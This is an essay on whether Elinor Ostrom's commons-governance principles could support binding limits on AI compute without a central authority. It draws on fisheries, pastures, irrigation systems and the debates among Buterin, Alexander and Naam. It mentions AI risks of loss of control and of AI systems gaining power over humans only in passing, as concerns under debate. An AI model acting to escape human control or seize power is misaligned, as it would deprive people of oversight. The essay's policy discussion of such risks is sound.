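# Polycentric commons governance as a model for limits on dangerous AI computing

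## Shared resources, AI compute and the question of a central authority

Polycentric commons governance is a way of managing a shared resource in which the users make and enforce the rules themselves, and several independent bodies hold the power to decide. The American political economist Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012) documented it in fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, work that won her the Nobel prize in economics in 2009. Her findings bear on the newer problem of how to govern the computing power used for artificial intelligence (AI). The most capable AI depends on very large amounts of this power, or compute, a term that covers both the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI and the amount of calculation they do. People who regard some of that AI as dangerous have proposed AI limits, which are rules that cap, set conditions on or halt the use of compute for it. Some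 of these people are also decentralists, who believe that no single actor should control a powerful technology, even for safety. They want the limits without the government, company or world body that would normally enforce them.

Whether they can have it depends partly on an old argument about cattle.

### Hardin's pasture

The usual form of the argument comes from the American ecologist Garrett Hardin. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) is mainly about population growth, but most people remember its example of a pasture "open to all". A herdsman is deciding whether to add one more animal. He would keep all the money from selling it, a gain Hardin scored as nearly +1. All the herdsmen would share the damage from the extra grazing, so his own loss would be only a fraction of −1. He therefore adds the animal, as does every other herdsman who makes the same calculation.

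Suppose ten herders share the field. One more cow brings its owner 1 unit and costs the village 2 units in lost grazing, spread evenly at 0.2 per herder. The owner comes out 0.8 ahead. That holds however many cows the neighbours have added, so all ten add one. Each herder has now gained 1 unit from his own cow and lost 0.2 ten times over, and is 1 unit worse off than if nobody had moved. (The total damage has to exceed the gain for the story to end badly. If the extra cow cost the village exactly 1 unit, as a quick reading of Hardin's figures might suggest, ten additions would leave everyone where they began.)

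In *Reflections on the Commons*, the opening chapter of *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) restated the story as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both do better if neither cheats than if both do. If two herders each stop at half of what the meadow can feed, they earn 10 units apiece. If only one stops there, the cheat earns 11 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, both earn nothing. Each herder therefore earns one unit more by cheating, whether the other shows restraint (11 instead of 10) or cheats (0 instead of −1). This result depends on the herders choosing separately and being unable to make a binding contract.

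Hardin argued that appeals to conscience fail because people who respond to them lose ground to people who don't, so voluntary restraint dies out. For commons that people take from, such as pasture, he proposed private property or something like it, because an owner who overgrazes his own field bears the loss himself. Air and water can't be fenced, so for sewage, smoke and other things people put into a commons, he proposed coercive laws or taxes that make polluting more expensive than cleaning up.

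Hardin recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". Taken literally, that allows for many arrangements besides a government agency. But Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues report in *The Drama of the Commons* (2002) that readers usually took it to mean people could agree on such rules only through the state, and usually through the national government. Hardin himself thought the officials who would run the system were "singularly liable to corruption" and asked who would watch them. Today's advocates of decentralization raise much the same concern.

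### Open access and governed commons

Ostrom objected that Hardin had generalized from one arrangement to all commons. He had described open access, in which no rules limit who may graze a pasture or how much. His arithmetic does not show that a governed commons must fail, such as a pasture that a village owns together, with a list of who may use it and customs about how many animals each may bring. Dietz and colleagues make the same point by distinguishing the resource from the regime, which is the set of rules people apply to it. A common-pool resource is one from which it is hard to exclude users and of which one person's use leaves less for others. Its users may run it as a community, a state or private owner may hold it, or it may have no rules at all.

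For Ostrom, the mistake of modeling herders as players in the prisoner's dilemma had practical consequences. The prisoners cannot change their situation because they are in jail, but herders can talk to each other and change the rules. An analyst who overlooks this difference will conclude that rescue has to come from outside. Many governments, particularly in developing countries, acted on that conclusion in the decades after the Second World War and took over forests, pastures and inshore fisheries. According to Dietz and colleagues, the results were sometimes disastrous because governments outlawed the local customs that had limited use but lacked the staff to monitor use themselves, which left the resources open to anyone.

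Hardin eventually made a partial concession in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* (1998), where he called it his "weightiest mistake" to have left out the adjective "unmanaged". He still wrote that a managed commons meant either socialism or private enterprise, whereas Ostrom's main claim was that many successful arrangements are neither.

Her first example was the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where roughly 100 fishers had been quarrelling, sometimes violently, over the best spots. In the early 1970s the local cooperative began working out a rota. Each September the fishers draw lots for a list of named sites. Each boat then moves one site east every day until January, and one site west every day after that, so everyone gets a turn at the good places as the fish migrate. The rota needs no inspectors, because a fisher whose turn it is at a rich site will be there early and would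 meet anyone trying to take his place. The fishers settle their few disputes at the coffeehouse. The system took more than ten years of trial and error to develop. The state also played some part, since national legislation gave such cooperatives authority over local arrangements, and the fishers deposit their signed list with the mayor and the local gendarme.

Ostrom wanted to know why some groups stop destroying the shared resources they depend on while others continue.

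### Four kinds of goods

The trap arises with only some of the things people use. Economists once worked with two categories, private goods and public goods. Elinor Ostrom and her husband Vincent, a political scientist, helped to replace these with four, based on how hard it is to keep people from using a good (excludability) and whether one person's use leaves less for others (subtractability).

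| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves about as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to keep people out** | Common-pool resource: a fishery | Public good: a weather forecast |
| **Easy to keep people out** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Toll good: a theatre performance |

Hardin's tragedy of the commons applies only to resources in the top left cell, where it is hard to keep people out and each person's use leaves less for others. Bread doesn't fit because the baker can refuse to hand it over. Weather forecasts don't fit because nobody can use them up, but they are hard to fund because everyone would rather let somebody else pay.

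The boundaries between the table's cells are not sharp, because the Ostroms treated both properties as matters of degree. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2022) stresses that a good's position also depends on current technology and institutions. A good that was open to all can stop being so when somebody invents a cheap way to keep people out. This matters for computer chips, which are owned, kept behind locked doors and marked with serial numbers.

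### What compute is and why anyone would limit it

Developers build a modern AI model by training it. A program called a neural network processes a very large body of text, images or other data and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers improve. During deployment, which follows training, people use the finished model, often running many copies at once. Training is the most compute-intensive part of development, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Each piece of data requires calculations across the network's weights, so the total computation grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the amount of data, and doubling both roughly quadruples it.

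Developers have kept paying for more compute because bigger training runs have kept producing better models. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of running estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly ten-thousandfold in all. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that one of the largest runs of known size, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5×10<sup>26</sup> arithmetical operations. An H100, the Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a standard unit of comparison, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so a single one would need about 16,000 years to complete that run. Developers therefore use data centres with many chips. The largest known one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of some 1.5 million H100s.

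Only a handful of companies work at that scale. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI ended 2025 with data centres drawing 1.9 gigawatts, up from 0.2 two years before and enough to power about 1.5 million American homes. OpenAI rents nearly all of that hardware from cloud companies, so a chip's user and owner are often different, and a limit might have to bind both. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five leading developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, though their share may grow quickly.

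*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups (summarised in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*). The first is malicious use, including cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The second is malfunction, from unreliability to people losing control of a system. The third is effects on society at large, such as lost jobs. Supporters of AI limits are mostly concerned about the weapons, the cyberattacks and the loss of control. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*).

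Compute is a crude proxy for how dangerous an AI system is. Sastry and colleagues warn that small specialised models can be dangerous too, and a cap on large training runs would miss them. But compute is easier to regulate than data, algorithms and finished models, which are easy to copy. Chips are physical objects, thousands of them together draw a conspicuous amount of power, and a few firms dominate the key steps in making them.

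### Why proposals reach for a central body

Garrido-Merchán argues in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that most thinking about AI governance starts either from the market, where firms own the data, models and chips and decide what to do with them, or from the state, where a regulator imposes rules from above. The paper covers AI governance in general, not hard limits, but limits make the state approach, if anything, more attractive. A developer that stops on its own is like Hardin's conscientious herder. It gives up the whole gain from a larger model, while its rivals carry on and the danger hardly falls.

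There are also practical reasons for a central authority. Someone has to count the chips, inspect the data centres and cut off violators, and a body with legal power over everyone can do all of that without asking permission. The concentrated supply chain would help it, because whoever controls the few chip makers has power over all their customers. Decentralists fear that power, and Sastry and colleagues, who see a large role for compute in governing AI, themselves list the concentration of power among the risks.

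### The argument for doing without one

A central authority, in what follows, is one body that can make, monitor and enforce a rule for everyone without the consent of any other. A limit is binding if it holds even against a party that would gain by breaking it. Set out in steps, the decentralist hope is this:

1. Communities have restrained themselves without a central authority.
2. Definable features of their institutions explain this.
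3. Dangerous AI compute resembles their resources in the respects that matter.
4. People can reproduce those features for AI compute.
5. So binding AI limits need no central authority.

People who dispute premise 1 object to the phrase "without a central authority"; few would now deny that places like Alanya exist. The fishers ran the rota, but a state backed the cooperative. Even in Ostrom's theoretical alternative, where the herders write their own contract, an external enforcer upholds it, and she noted that this enforcer might fail to do so. A sceptic can read such cases as self-government backed by a state, and no comparable authority governs the world's AI developers.

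Ostrom's eight design principles, features she found in long-lasting institutions for shared resources, are the usual candidate for premise 2. But it is hard to show that these features cause institutions to last. Scholars of the commons met at Annapolis in 1985 to pool their cases, and according to Dietz and colleagues, one lesson they took away was that the data then available might let them establish only correlations. Larger comparative studies have followed, but the question of causation remains.

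Premise 3 is probably the most open to objection. If owners can keep others from using their chips, compute looks more like a private good, such as bread, than a shared resource, such as fish in a bay. Garrido-Merchán nevertheless counts compute among the layers of AI that communities can hold as a commons. The shared resource at stake may instead be public safety, which would make AI more like Hardin's polluted stream than his pasture. Another difficulty is scale, since the model would have to extend from a bay to a planet. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* argues that local and global problems have a fundamentally similar logical structure, so lessons from small communities carry over to cooperation between states.

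A critic of premise 4 can cite Ostrom herself, who wrote that groups may fail when their members cannot communicate or trust each other, when powerful members benefit from the current arrangement, or when outside changes arrive too fast for the rules to adjust. Training compute for the leading models has grown ten-thousandfold in less than the decade that Alanya's fishers had to experiment with their maps.

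Someone who accepts all four premises can still doubt the conclusion. A fishery can survive occasional cheating. If a single forbidden training run could do irreversible harm, a limit on AI computing would need much better compliance than any fishery has needed.

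## What decentralists reject in AI limits and what they could accept

Some decentralists take the dangers of AI seriously and still oppose the usual remedies. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls his version of this position d/acc, short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. "Differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) argues for technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, and for technologies that spread power. Buterin thinks the two aims belong together because free societies do well when defence is easy, whereas he expects easy attack to lead to a period of general conflict and then rule by the strongest.

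### The case against a central controller

Buterin mainly argues that whoever controls AI may itself be the danger. If one body decides which AI everyone may build, its mistakes affect everyone and no rival can correct them. His evidence comes from Covid. Research funded by several large governments may have started the pandemic, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air, and compulsory distancing and vaccination caused a political backlash that he thinks could last for decades. These examples only partly support his argument. Scientists still dispute where the virus came from, and if it did come from a laboratory, one could equally conclude that laboratories needed stricter policing. But the WHO example shows that a central authority can be wrong for years about something important.

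Buterin also expects governments that pass AI safety laws to exempt, by default, their own militaries and the companies that work closely with them. He thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, because they are willing to do frightening things and they make mistakes. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty gives his argument some support. Buterin counts non-proliferation as a success so far, but the treaty recognizes five states as nuclear powers and forbids the bomb to its other members.

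Decentralists also worry that emergency powers will outlast the emergency. Buterin says that where attack is easy, somebody may pose as a protector and stay in power permanently. This could happen only if nobody could remove the protector later, which is plausible if the protector alone holds the most capable AI. It is less plausible for an agency that only inspects data centres, and many regulators have never come close to holding that kind of power.

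The argument about surveillance starts from the falling cost of computing. Buterin expects that in about five years a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do now. A limit that began with data centres would then have to lapse or extend to computers in people's homes. He mentions a hypothetical "freedom tag" that everyone would wear, which would upload sound and video all day for machines to interpret. Five years looks too short for training. Even if a laptop were as fast as an H100, training methods would have to become some 16,000 times more efficient for it to repeat the Grok 4 training run within a year. The forecast is more believable for running a finished model, which takes far less computation.

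Some decentralists distrust the warnings themselves. The software engineer Ian Duncan (2026), in *Who Owns the Machines?*, worries less about a rogue superintelligence than about a handful of companies using the fear of one to lock everyone else out. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that experts without ties to the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control over our future. The survey is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but it won't reassure someone who worries that a few companies will end up with too much power, whatever their motives.

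### The dispute over Plan C

Buterin has accused Alexander of defending such an outcome. The quarrel grew out of a wave of alarm in September 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, traces the alarm to the researcher Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic and said that neither it nor OpenAI, a previous employer, was acting responsibly. Alexander later coined the name SURA, "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", for the view, which he opposes, that safety-minded employees, companies and countries should stop even if others carry on.

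Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes Alexander's reasoning in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Plan A means all the ways of working towards a global pause, and Plan C means everything else. Alexander prefers Plan A but expects it to fail, so he wants careful companies to remain strong enough for Plan C, and he thinks SURA would weaken them.

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Buterin describes Plan C more narrowly. In his version, the companies that care most about safety race to widen their lead. Just before AI becomes truly dangerous, they would agree among themselves to pause and work on making one system safe. They would release it at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up. EconoTimes' news report *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) gives a harsher version in which the leading company also halts its rivals' work worldwide.

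Buterin's objection is partly moral and draws on Alexander's own older essays. Alexander once called logical argument an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, unlike violence, a symmetric weapon that works equally well for anyone. Buterin thinks Plan C is symmetric too, because anyone can believe that AI is dangerous, that they are the good guys and that they must therefore build it first. A Chinese laboratory or an American general could believe this as sincerely as Anthropic does.

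Another objection is practical. If several laboratories adopted Plan C, each might treat another's faster progress or weaker safeguards as a threat, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). The careful companies would then race one another, much like Hardin's herders. Buterin also doubts that the leader could keep control under such pressure, or that anyone knows a powerful system can be aligned, meaning made to act reliably on human values. Even if all went well, he argues, people outside the leader's country would have no enforceable claim to a share of the gains. He says he has only "medium confidence" in these views.

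Alexander answered that Buterin was attacking his fallback. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as saying that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He denies only that one side should give up if bargaining fails. He would not ask Ukraine to surrender, or a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace offers a different comparison, in which drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government and a group of citizens is arming to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace clearly thinks the government should arrest both groups.

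But the government in Pace's Mexico example can arrest both groups, while Ukraine can't call on anyone who could stop the war. Which comparison fits depends on whether anyone can enforce a limit on all the competitors. Alexander wants a mutual pause, and Buterin writes that if limits are necessary, they should apply to everyone equally. Much of their disagreement is about what to do when nobody can enforce a limit on everyone. Both would prefer a limit enforced without a central authority to Plan C.

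### Many AIs instead of one

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam rejects the idea of a trusted winner. His *two ai futures to choose from* contrasts a "Singleton", one supremely powerful AI built first by the most trustworthy people, with a "Plural" world in which almost everyone has access to powerful AI. The Singleton is safe only if its builders get the design right, while the Plural world relies on many people being able to defend themselves and check one another.

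In the interview *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) argues that broad access lets defenders find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. He thinks several competing companies with closed models are already much less risky than one company, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lower the risk of monopoly further. He would also like people to use their AIs to check each other's AIs. He doesn't think the market has to end in monopoly, since customers can switch between language models at almost no cost.

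Naam was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and left at three. He repeats the observation that people from such backgrounds tend to fear the concentration of power much more than its spread. He concedes that every technology has caused damage, but he regards the proposed cures for AI misuse as a risk factor for totalitarianism. He said he would change his mind if he came to believe that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. Evidence could bear on that claim, and many of the researchers in Alexander's survey seem to believe something close to it.

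### Whether defence can keep up

Wide access also helps attackers. Anthropic has said that powerful models could help people carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests. Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, quotes these statements and argues that they amount to a ban on open weights, which Anthropic denies having advocated. The same test does burden open models more, because a company can withdraw a closed model if someone finds a danger later but can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

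Naam's mutual checking also has a weakness. It works best if the AIs make different mistakes, but companies that use similar methods and data may build models with the same blind spots.

Defence also takes time. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and urged a faster switch to newer standards. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that week in *AI #197* that discoveries like these could have terrifying consequences, especially if American companies with closed models did not have a large lead. If an equally capable model had been public, attackers could have looked for the same flaws while everyone else was still replacing their software. A decentralist might reply that the lead has left two companies and one government holding knowledge that could be used against everyone else. Both points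 seem partly right, and it is hard to see how wider access alone would settle the matter.

Buterin says the criticism he found most compelling was about timing. With fifty years to prepare, people could build all the defences he wants. But if AI as capable as humans is three years away and superintelligence comes three years after that, somebody also has to slow the dangerous work. In response, he said which restrictions he could support.

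### Where decentralists part ways

Buterin criticizes people who want decentralized acceleration without the defensive part, some of whom call themselves d/acc while describing their focus as "OFFENSE". He grants that spreading AI widely may prevent a dictatorship by whichever group they fear. But he argues that it does not make attacks harder, so a catastrophe could still happen, and someone could still use it to take power by offering protection. Spreading AI widely also does not help if AI systems gain power over humans in general.

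He has doubts about slowing down, too. Delay deprives people of the benefits of new technology, and whoever cheats most will get ahead, so he thinks restraint can work for a time but not forever. He also criticized SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for models costing more than $100 million to train, because it was tied too closely to the technology of the day. A Chinese company, DeepSeek, soon trained a leading model for about $6 million. He disagreed with critics who called the bill a threat to open-source AI.

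Buterin prefers liability, under which people who cause harm with AI can be sued. He would place it mainly on users, since they decide what the AI does, but also on the companies that build it or offer it as a service. He suggests extending it to the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks into on its way to causing a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure their machines. Liability avoids a licensing body, but it still depends on courts, and he admits it would not reach militaries. If it proved too weak, he would accept a temporary worldwide cut in compute through hardware that several international bodies control jointly.

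Other writers would set different limits. Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, proposes a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Gold thinks this would slow the leading companies, though they could still build more dangerous models for internal use. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026), who works for a company that serves open-weight models, would instead leave those models alone and have the government stop frontier development, arguing that companies won't regulate themselves.

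### Two tests for a limit

Despite these differences, the arguments suggest that decentralists who accept some limit on AI would set three conditions. A limit is decentralist-compatible if no single actor can impose, lift or abuse it, the people it affects share in making it, and it does not put ordinary users under surveillance. The first condition addresses the fear that a central authority will make mistakes or hold on to its power. The second follows from Buterin's demand that limits treat everyone equally, but eight billion people can hardly each have a vote, so they would need some form of representation. The third still allows inspections of large data centres, and Buterin's own hardware proposal leaves consumer devices alone to avoid surveillance of ordinary users.

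The second test is whether the limit binds everyone, including those who would gain by breaking it. The military exemption matters here because a limit that armies can ignore fails to bind some of the parties with the most to gain. The two tests conflict, because an organisation strong enough to stop an army or a trillion-dollar company is also the kind decentralists fear.

### Three hard cases

A government that bans the export of advanced chips can impose and lift the ban alone, and the foreigners who lose access have no say. Buterin objects that export controls rest on trusting one's own side and not the other. He is especially wary of the analyst Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States race to a decisive advantage and then more or less force China to accept a cap. An export ban can bind foreign buyers to some extent, though Anthropic, in a passage that Iaso quotes, complains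 of "rampant smuggling". It does not limit the country's own developers or military. It therefore fails the first test and passes the second only for foreign buyers.

A voluntary pledge looks better to a decentralist, because nobody imposes it or watches the users. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it and asked governments to require the same of every other leading developer. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours, according to Gold. But the companies wrote the terms, other affected people had no guaranteed say in them, and each company can withdraw. Amodei's appeal to governments suggests he did not expect promises alone to bind everyone.

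The researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a stronger pledge, in which one company stops its capability research, moves the staff to safety and product work, and resumes if the pause does not lead others to stop. Under this pledge, a company loses less by going first and its rivals have a reason to follow, but a single rival that refuses to stop could end the pause. Irving warns that companies are not used to acting on the ambiguous evidence they would have about one another's intentions.

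In a token-weighted vote, people who hold a network's digital tokens vote in proportion to how many they own. Because tokens are for sale, one buyer can take control of a network that looks decentralized because it has thousands of holders. Suppose a network has a million tokens at $100 each, and its members have voted for a cap that prevents a developer from training a model worth $1 billion to it. A majority of the tokens would cost about $50 million. Even if the buying drove the average price up tenfold, the developer could pay $500 million, repeal the cap and still profit. People who own no tokens would have no vote, even if the model might hurt them badly.

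*The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (Buterin, 2015) described this kind of weakness in systems that let many computers agree on a shared record. These systems can withstand attackers up to a certain size, but an attacker large enough to succeed can attack at no cost. Buterin has since called the concentration of staking (locking up tokens to help run the network) one of the biggest risks to Ethereum. His outline, reported in The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls staking centralization 'one of the biggest risks' to Ethereum*, warns that any real authority left to those who stake tokens could become a way to extract profit.

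An honest majority would still have trouble enforcing its decision. The network's software can withhold tokens from a member who breaks the cap, but a developer that owns its chips and does not need the tokens can keep training.

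## Ostrom's eight design principles and the field evidence for them

Many of the people in *Governing the Commons* could have ignored their neighbours as easily as an AI developer could ignore a token vote. A farmer in a dry summer, for example, could open his canal gate without anyone's help. Ostrom looked for places where people had still kept to the limits they had set themselves. The youngest institutions she chose were more than 100 years old and the oldest more than 1,000.

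### Cows in Törbel

Törbel is a village of about 600 people in the Swiss canton of Valais. Its families own their gardens, grain fields and vineyards privately but hold the high summer pastures and the forests in common. In 1483 the residents signed articles founding an association to regulate the shared land. An outsider who bought a field in the village gained no right to the pasture, and the members decided whether to admit him to the association.

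A rule from 1517 forbids any citizen to send more cows up the mountain than he can feed through the winter. The anthropologist Robert Netting, whose fieldwork Ostrom used, found the rule still in force. The rule is easy to check because the herdsmen have to count the cows on arrival anyway, to work out each family's share of the summer's cheese. An official can fine a family that exceeds its quota and keep half the fine. The cattle owners meet every year to elect officials and discuss the rules. They usually owe work on the paths, corrals and meadows in proportion to the cattle they send.

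In the forest, the village forester marks the trees that are ready, and teams of households fell them and pile the logs into roughly equal stacks. Then they draw lots for the stacks, so nobody gains by making one bigger than the rest. Nobody may cut timber at any other time of year.

Netting argued that the villagers knew the merits of private ownership, since they had used it alongside common ownership for five centuries. Common ownership suited land that yielded little per hectare or yielded unreliably, and that people could use only in large tracts. Reports of overgrazing are rare across the Swiss Alps. Some of the exceptions are pastures that several villages shared without any joint rules.

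### Water in Valencia

Eight main canals carry water from the Turia River to 16,000 hectares of farmland around the Spanish city of Valencia. More than 80% of the farms are smaller than one hectare. In 1435, 84 farmers from two of the canals met in a monastery to approve formal rules, many of which were already customary. The farmers on each of seven canals elect a chief officer, the syndic, who must farm land that the canal waters.

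When water is low, as it usually is, it passes from farm to farm in a fixed order. On his turn, a farmer may take as much as his crops need, provided he wastes none. If he hasn't opened his gate when the water arrives, he must wait for the next round, so he tends to be at the canal early. There he watches the farmer ahead of him and is watched by the one behind. Paid guards called ditch-riders also patrol, and the farmers watch them too. In a severe drought, the crops in greatest need get water first.

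Disputes go to the Tribunal de las Aguas, a water court that meets on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral. The syndics question the parties, who appear without lawyers, and decide on the spot. The syndic whose canal is involved takes no part in the decision.

The best figures on compliance come from nearby Castellón, which had a similar system and whose books of fines for 1443 and 1486 survive. They record 441 fines in the first year and 499 in the second, including about 200 each year for taking water illegally. Ostrom estimated that about 1,000 households each had 25 chances a year to steal water, which gives a recorded theft rate of 0.8% of 25,000 chances. If the guards missed three thefts out of four, the rate would still be only about 3%, even though the fines were a few pennies at most. The system continued despite a recorded theft roughly every other day.

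### The eight principles

The rules for cows in Törbel would be useless in Valencia. Ostrom therefore based her design principles on what lay behind the particular rules. Slightly condensed, they are:

1. Clearly defined boundaries. Everyone knows which people or households may take from the resource, and where the resource begins and ends. Otherwise outsiders can harvest whatever the members save.
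2. Congruence with local conditions. Rules about when, where, how and how much people may take suit the place, and they match the rules about the labour, materials or money people must put in. This guards against unworkable rules and against some users paying for what others take.
3. Collective-choice arrangements. Most people who live under the everyday rules can take part in changing them. They are usually the first to notice when a rule has stopped working.
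4. Monitoring. The people who check the state of the resource and the behaviour of its users are users themselves or answer to the users. Few people will hold back if they suspect that others are cheating.
5. Graduated sanctions. Users who break a rule are likely to receive a penalty that depends on the seriousness and context of the offence, from other users, from officials who answer to them, or from both. A harsh fine can turn a usually honest farmer, who cheated once in desperation, against the whole system.
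6. Conflict-resolution mechanisms. Users and officials can quickly reach a cheap local forum for their disputes. Even a simple rule needs one. If every farmer must send one person for a day to clean the canals, somebody has to decide whether a child counts, and whether four hours is a day.
7. Minimal recognition of rights to organize. Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to devise their own institutions. If they do, anyone who dislikes a local rule can go over the heads of the people who made it.
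8. Nested enterprises, for resources that belong to larger systems. Users organize all these activities, from taking water to settling disputes, in several layers. The farmers on a side channel can't settle by themselves how to share the river.

A later version of the list, *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, renames the second principle "proportional equivalence between benefits and costs". It also expands the seventh principle to include users' long-term rights to the resource, which give them a reason to look after it.

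### A fishery with too many nets

The fishery at Mawelle, a village at the southern tip of Sri Lanka, failed despite its ingenious rules. Fishers caught anchovies from the beach with nets half a mile long, and there was room to use only two at a time. They used the nets in a fixed order, so each got a turn at the better places and hours. The anthropologist Paul Alexander never saw a quarrel over that order in his two years there, although three men were murdered in the village during that time.

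The fishers had no effective limit on the number of nets. Eight people usually owned a net, with one share each, so 20 nets made 160 shares and a man with one share received 1/160 of the catch. His two sons would each get 1/320 if they split that share, but 1/168 if one of them helped to build a 21st net instead. The family would nearly double its portion at the expense of the other fishers, just as Hardin's herders gain at each other's expense by adding cows to a shared pasture.

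A law limited the nets to the 32 registered in 1933, but officials did not enforce it. Then a new road and an ice factory made fresh fish valuable, and by 1945 there were 71 nets. The next year a government agent agreed to a new limit of 77, which slowed the growth but did not stop it. In the 1960s two faction leaders used political connections to register 24 more. The other fishers tried to shut out the new nets by restarting the rotation just before their turn came. This led to a brawl at sea, and the police stayed for weeks afterward to make sure the new nets were included. By 1971 the average net went into the water seven times a year.

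Ostrom stressed that the fishers understood what was happening and had shown they could make good rules. But they had no authority to enforce a limit once officials sided with the newcomers. The fishery lacked her first and seventh principles, and the rotation, though clever, could not make up for that.

### How Ostrom reached the principles

Ostrom drew the principles from her long-lived cases and then compared these cases with others. Her summary table has 14 entries, some covering several places. She rated six entries robust, three fragile and five failures. The robust ones met every principle that applied to them, and no failure met more than three. She rated Alanya, the Turkish fishery with the rota, only fragile, partly because nothing limited how many people could fish there.

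Much of this result is true by construction. As Ostrom acknowledged, the long-lived cases were bound to fit the principles because she had written the principles to summarize them. Five of the six robust entries are such cases. The sixth is more informative because it covers groups of Californian groundwater users who are also listed among the failures for the period before they reorganized.

The failed cases are the main test of the principles, and there are only five. Each lacks so many principles at once that Ostrom's table can't show which ones matter. A village with seven of the eight might do as well as one with all eight, or it might collapse. The coding is also a little rough, since Mawelle has two principles in the text and three in the table.

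The comparison also shows only a correlation, since villagers who already trust each other may find it easier both to limit grazing and to run a court. Ostrom called her list "still quite speculative" and would not say the principles were necessary for success.

### The review of 2010

Twenty years later, three researchers at Indiana University, where Ostrom worked, tested the principles on a much larger scale. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies published since her book. Two people scored each study from 1 (strong evidence against the principles) to 5 (strong evidence in favour), and used the lower score when they disagreed. The average was 3.73. The nine purely theoretical studies averaged only 2.33, so much of the criticism came from writers who had not tested the principles against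 field data.

The more detailed studies supplied 77 cases. For each one, Cox and colleagues recorded whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term and whether each principle was present. They left a blank where the evidence was unclear, and the numbers below exclude those blanks. They also split three principles in two, since a group can, for example, define its membership clearly but not the boundaries of its forest.

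| Principle | Feature | Successes that had it | Failures that had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| 1 | Clear where the resource ends | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| 2 | Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 2 | Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3 | Users can take part in changing the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
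| 4 | Monitors present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| 4 | Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| 5 | Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| 6 | Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| 7 | Outside governments accept the users' rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| 8 | Nested layers of organization | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Every feature was more common among the successes. The gap is widest for monitors who answer to the users and for benefits in proportion to contributions. The review describes two forests in Nepal that show how such accountability can work. In one, the users hired, paid and supervised two watchmen. In the other, local authorities paid the guards and the users did not supervise them, and by the end of the study people were taking too much timber.

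Nesting has the weakest support. Nearly two thirds of the failures also had it, and it was the only feature whose link with success was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. This is a concern for anyone who hopes to extend village institutions to something much larger, because nesting is the principle meant to make that possible.

These figures need some caution. The apparently strong result for proportionality rests on only 22 cases. The blanks may also not be random, since researchers will probably mention a village water court they admire but may not think to note that a ruined fishery had no court. About two thirds of the 91 studies set out to assess the principles, which may have biased them towards finding support. That concern is weakened by the studies that never mentioned the principles, which were, if anything, slightly more favourable, with an average of 3.97 against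 3.60.

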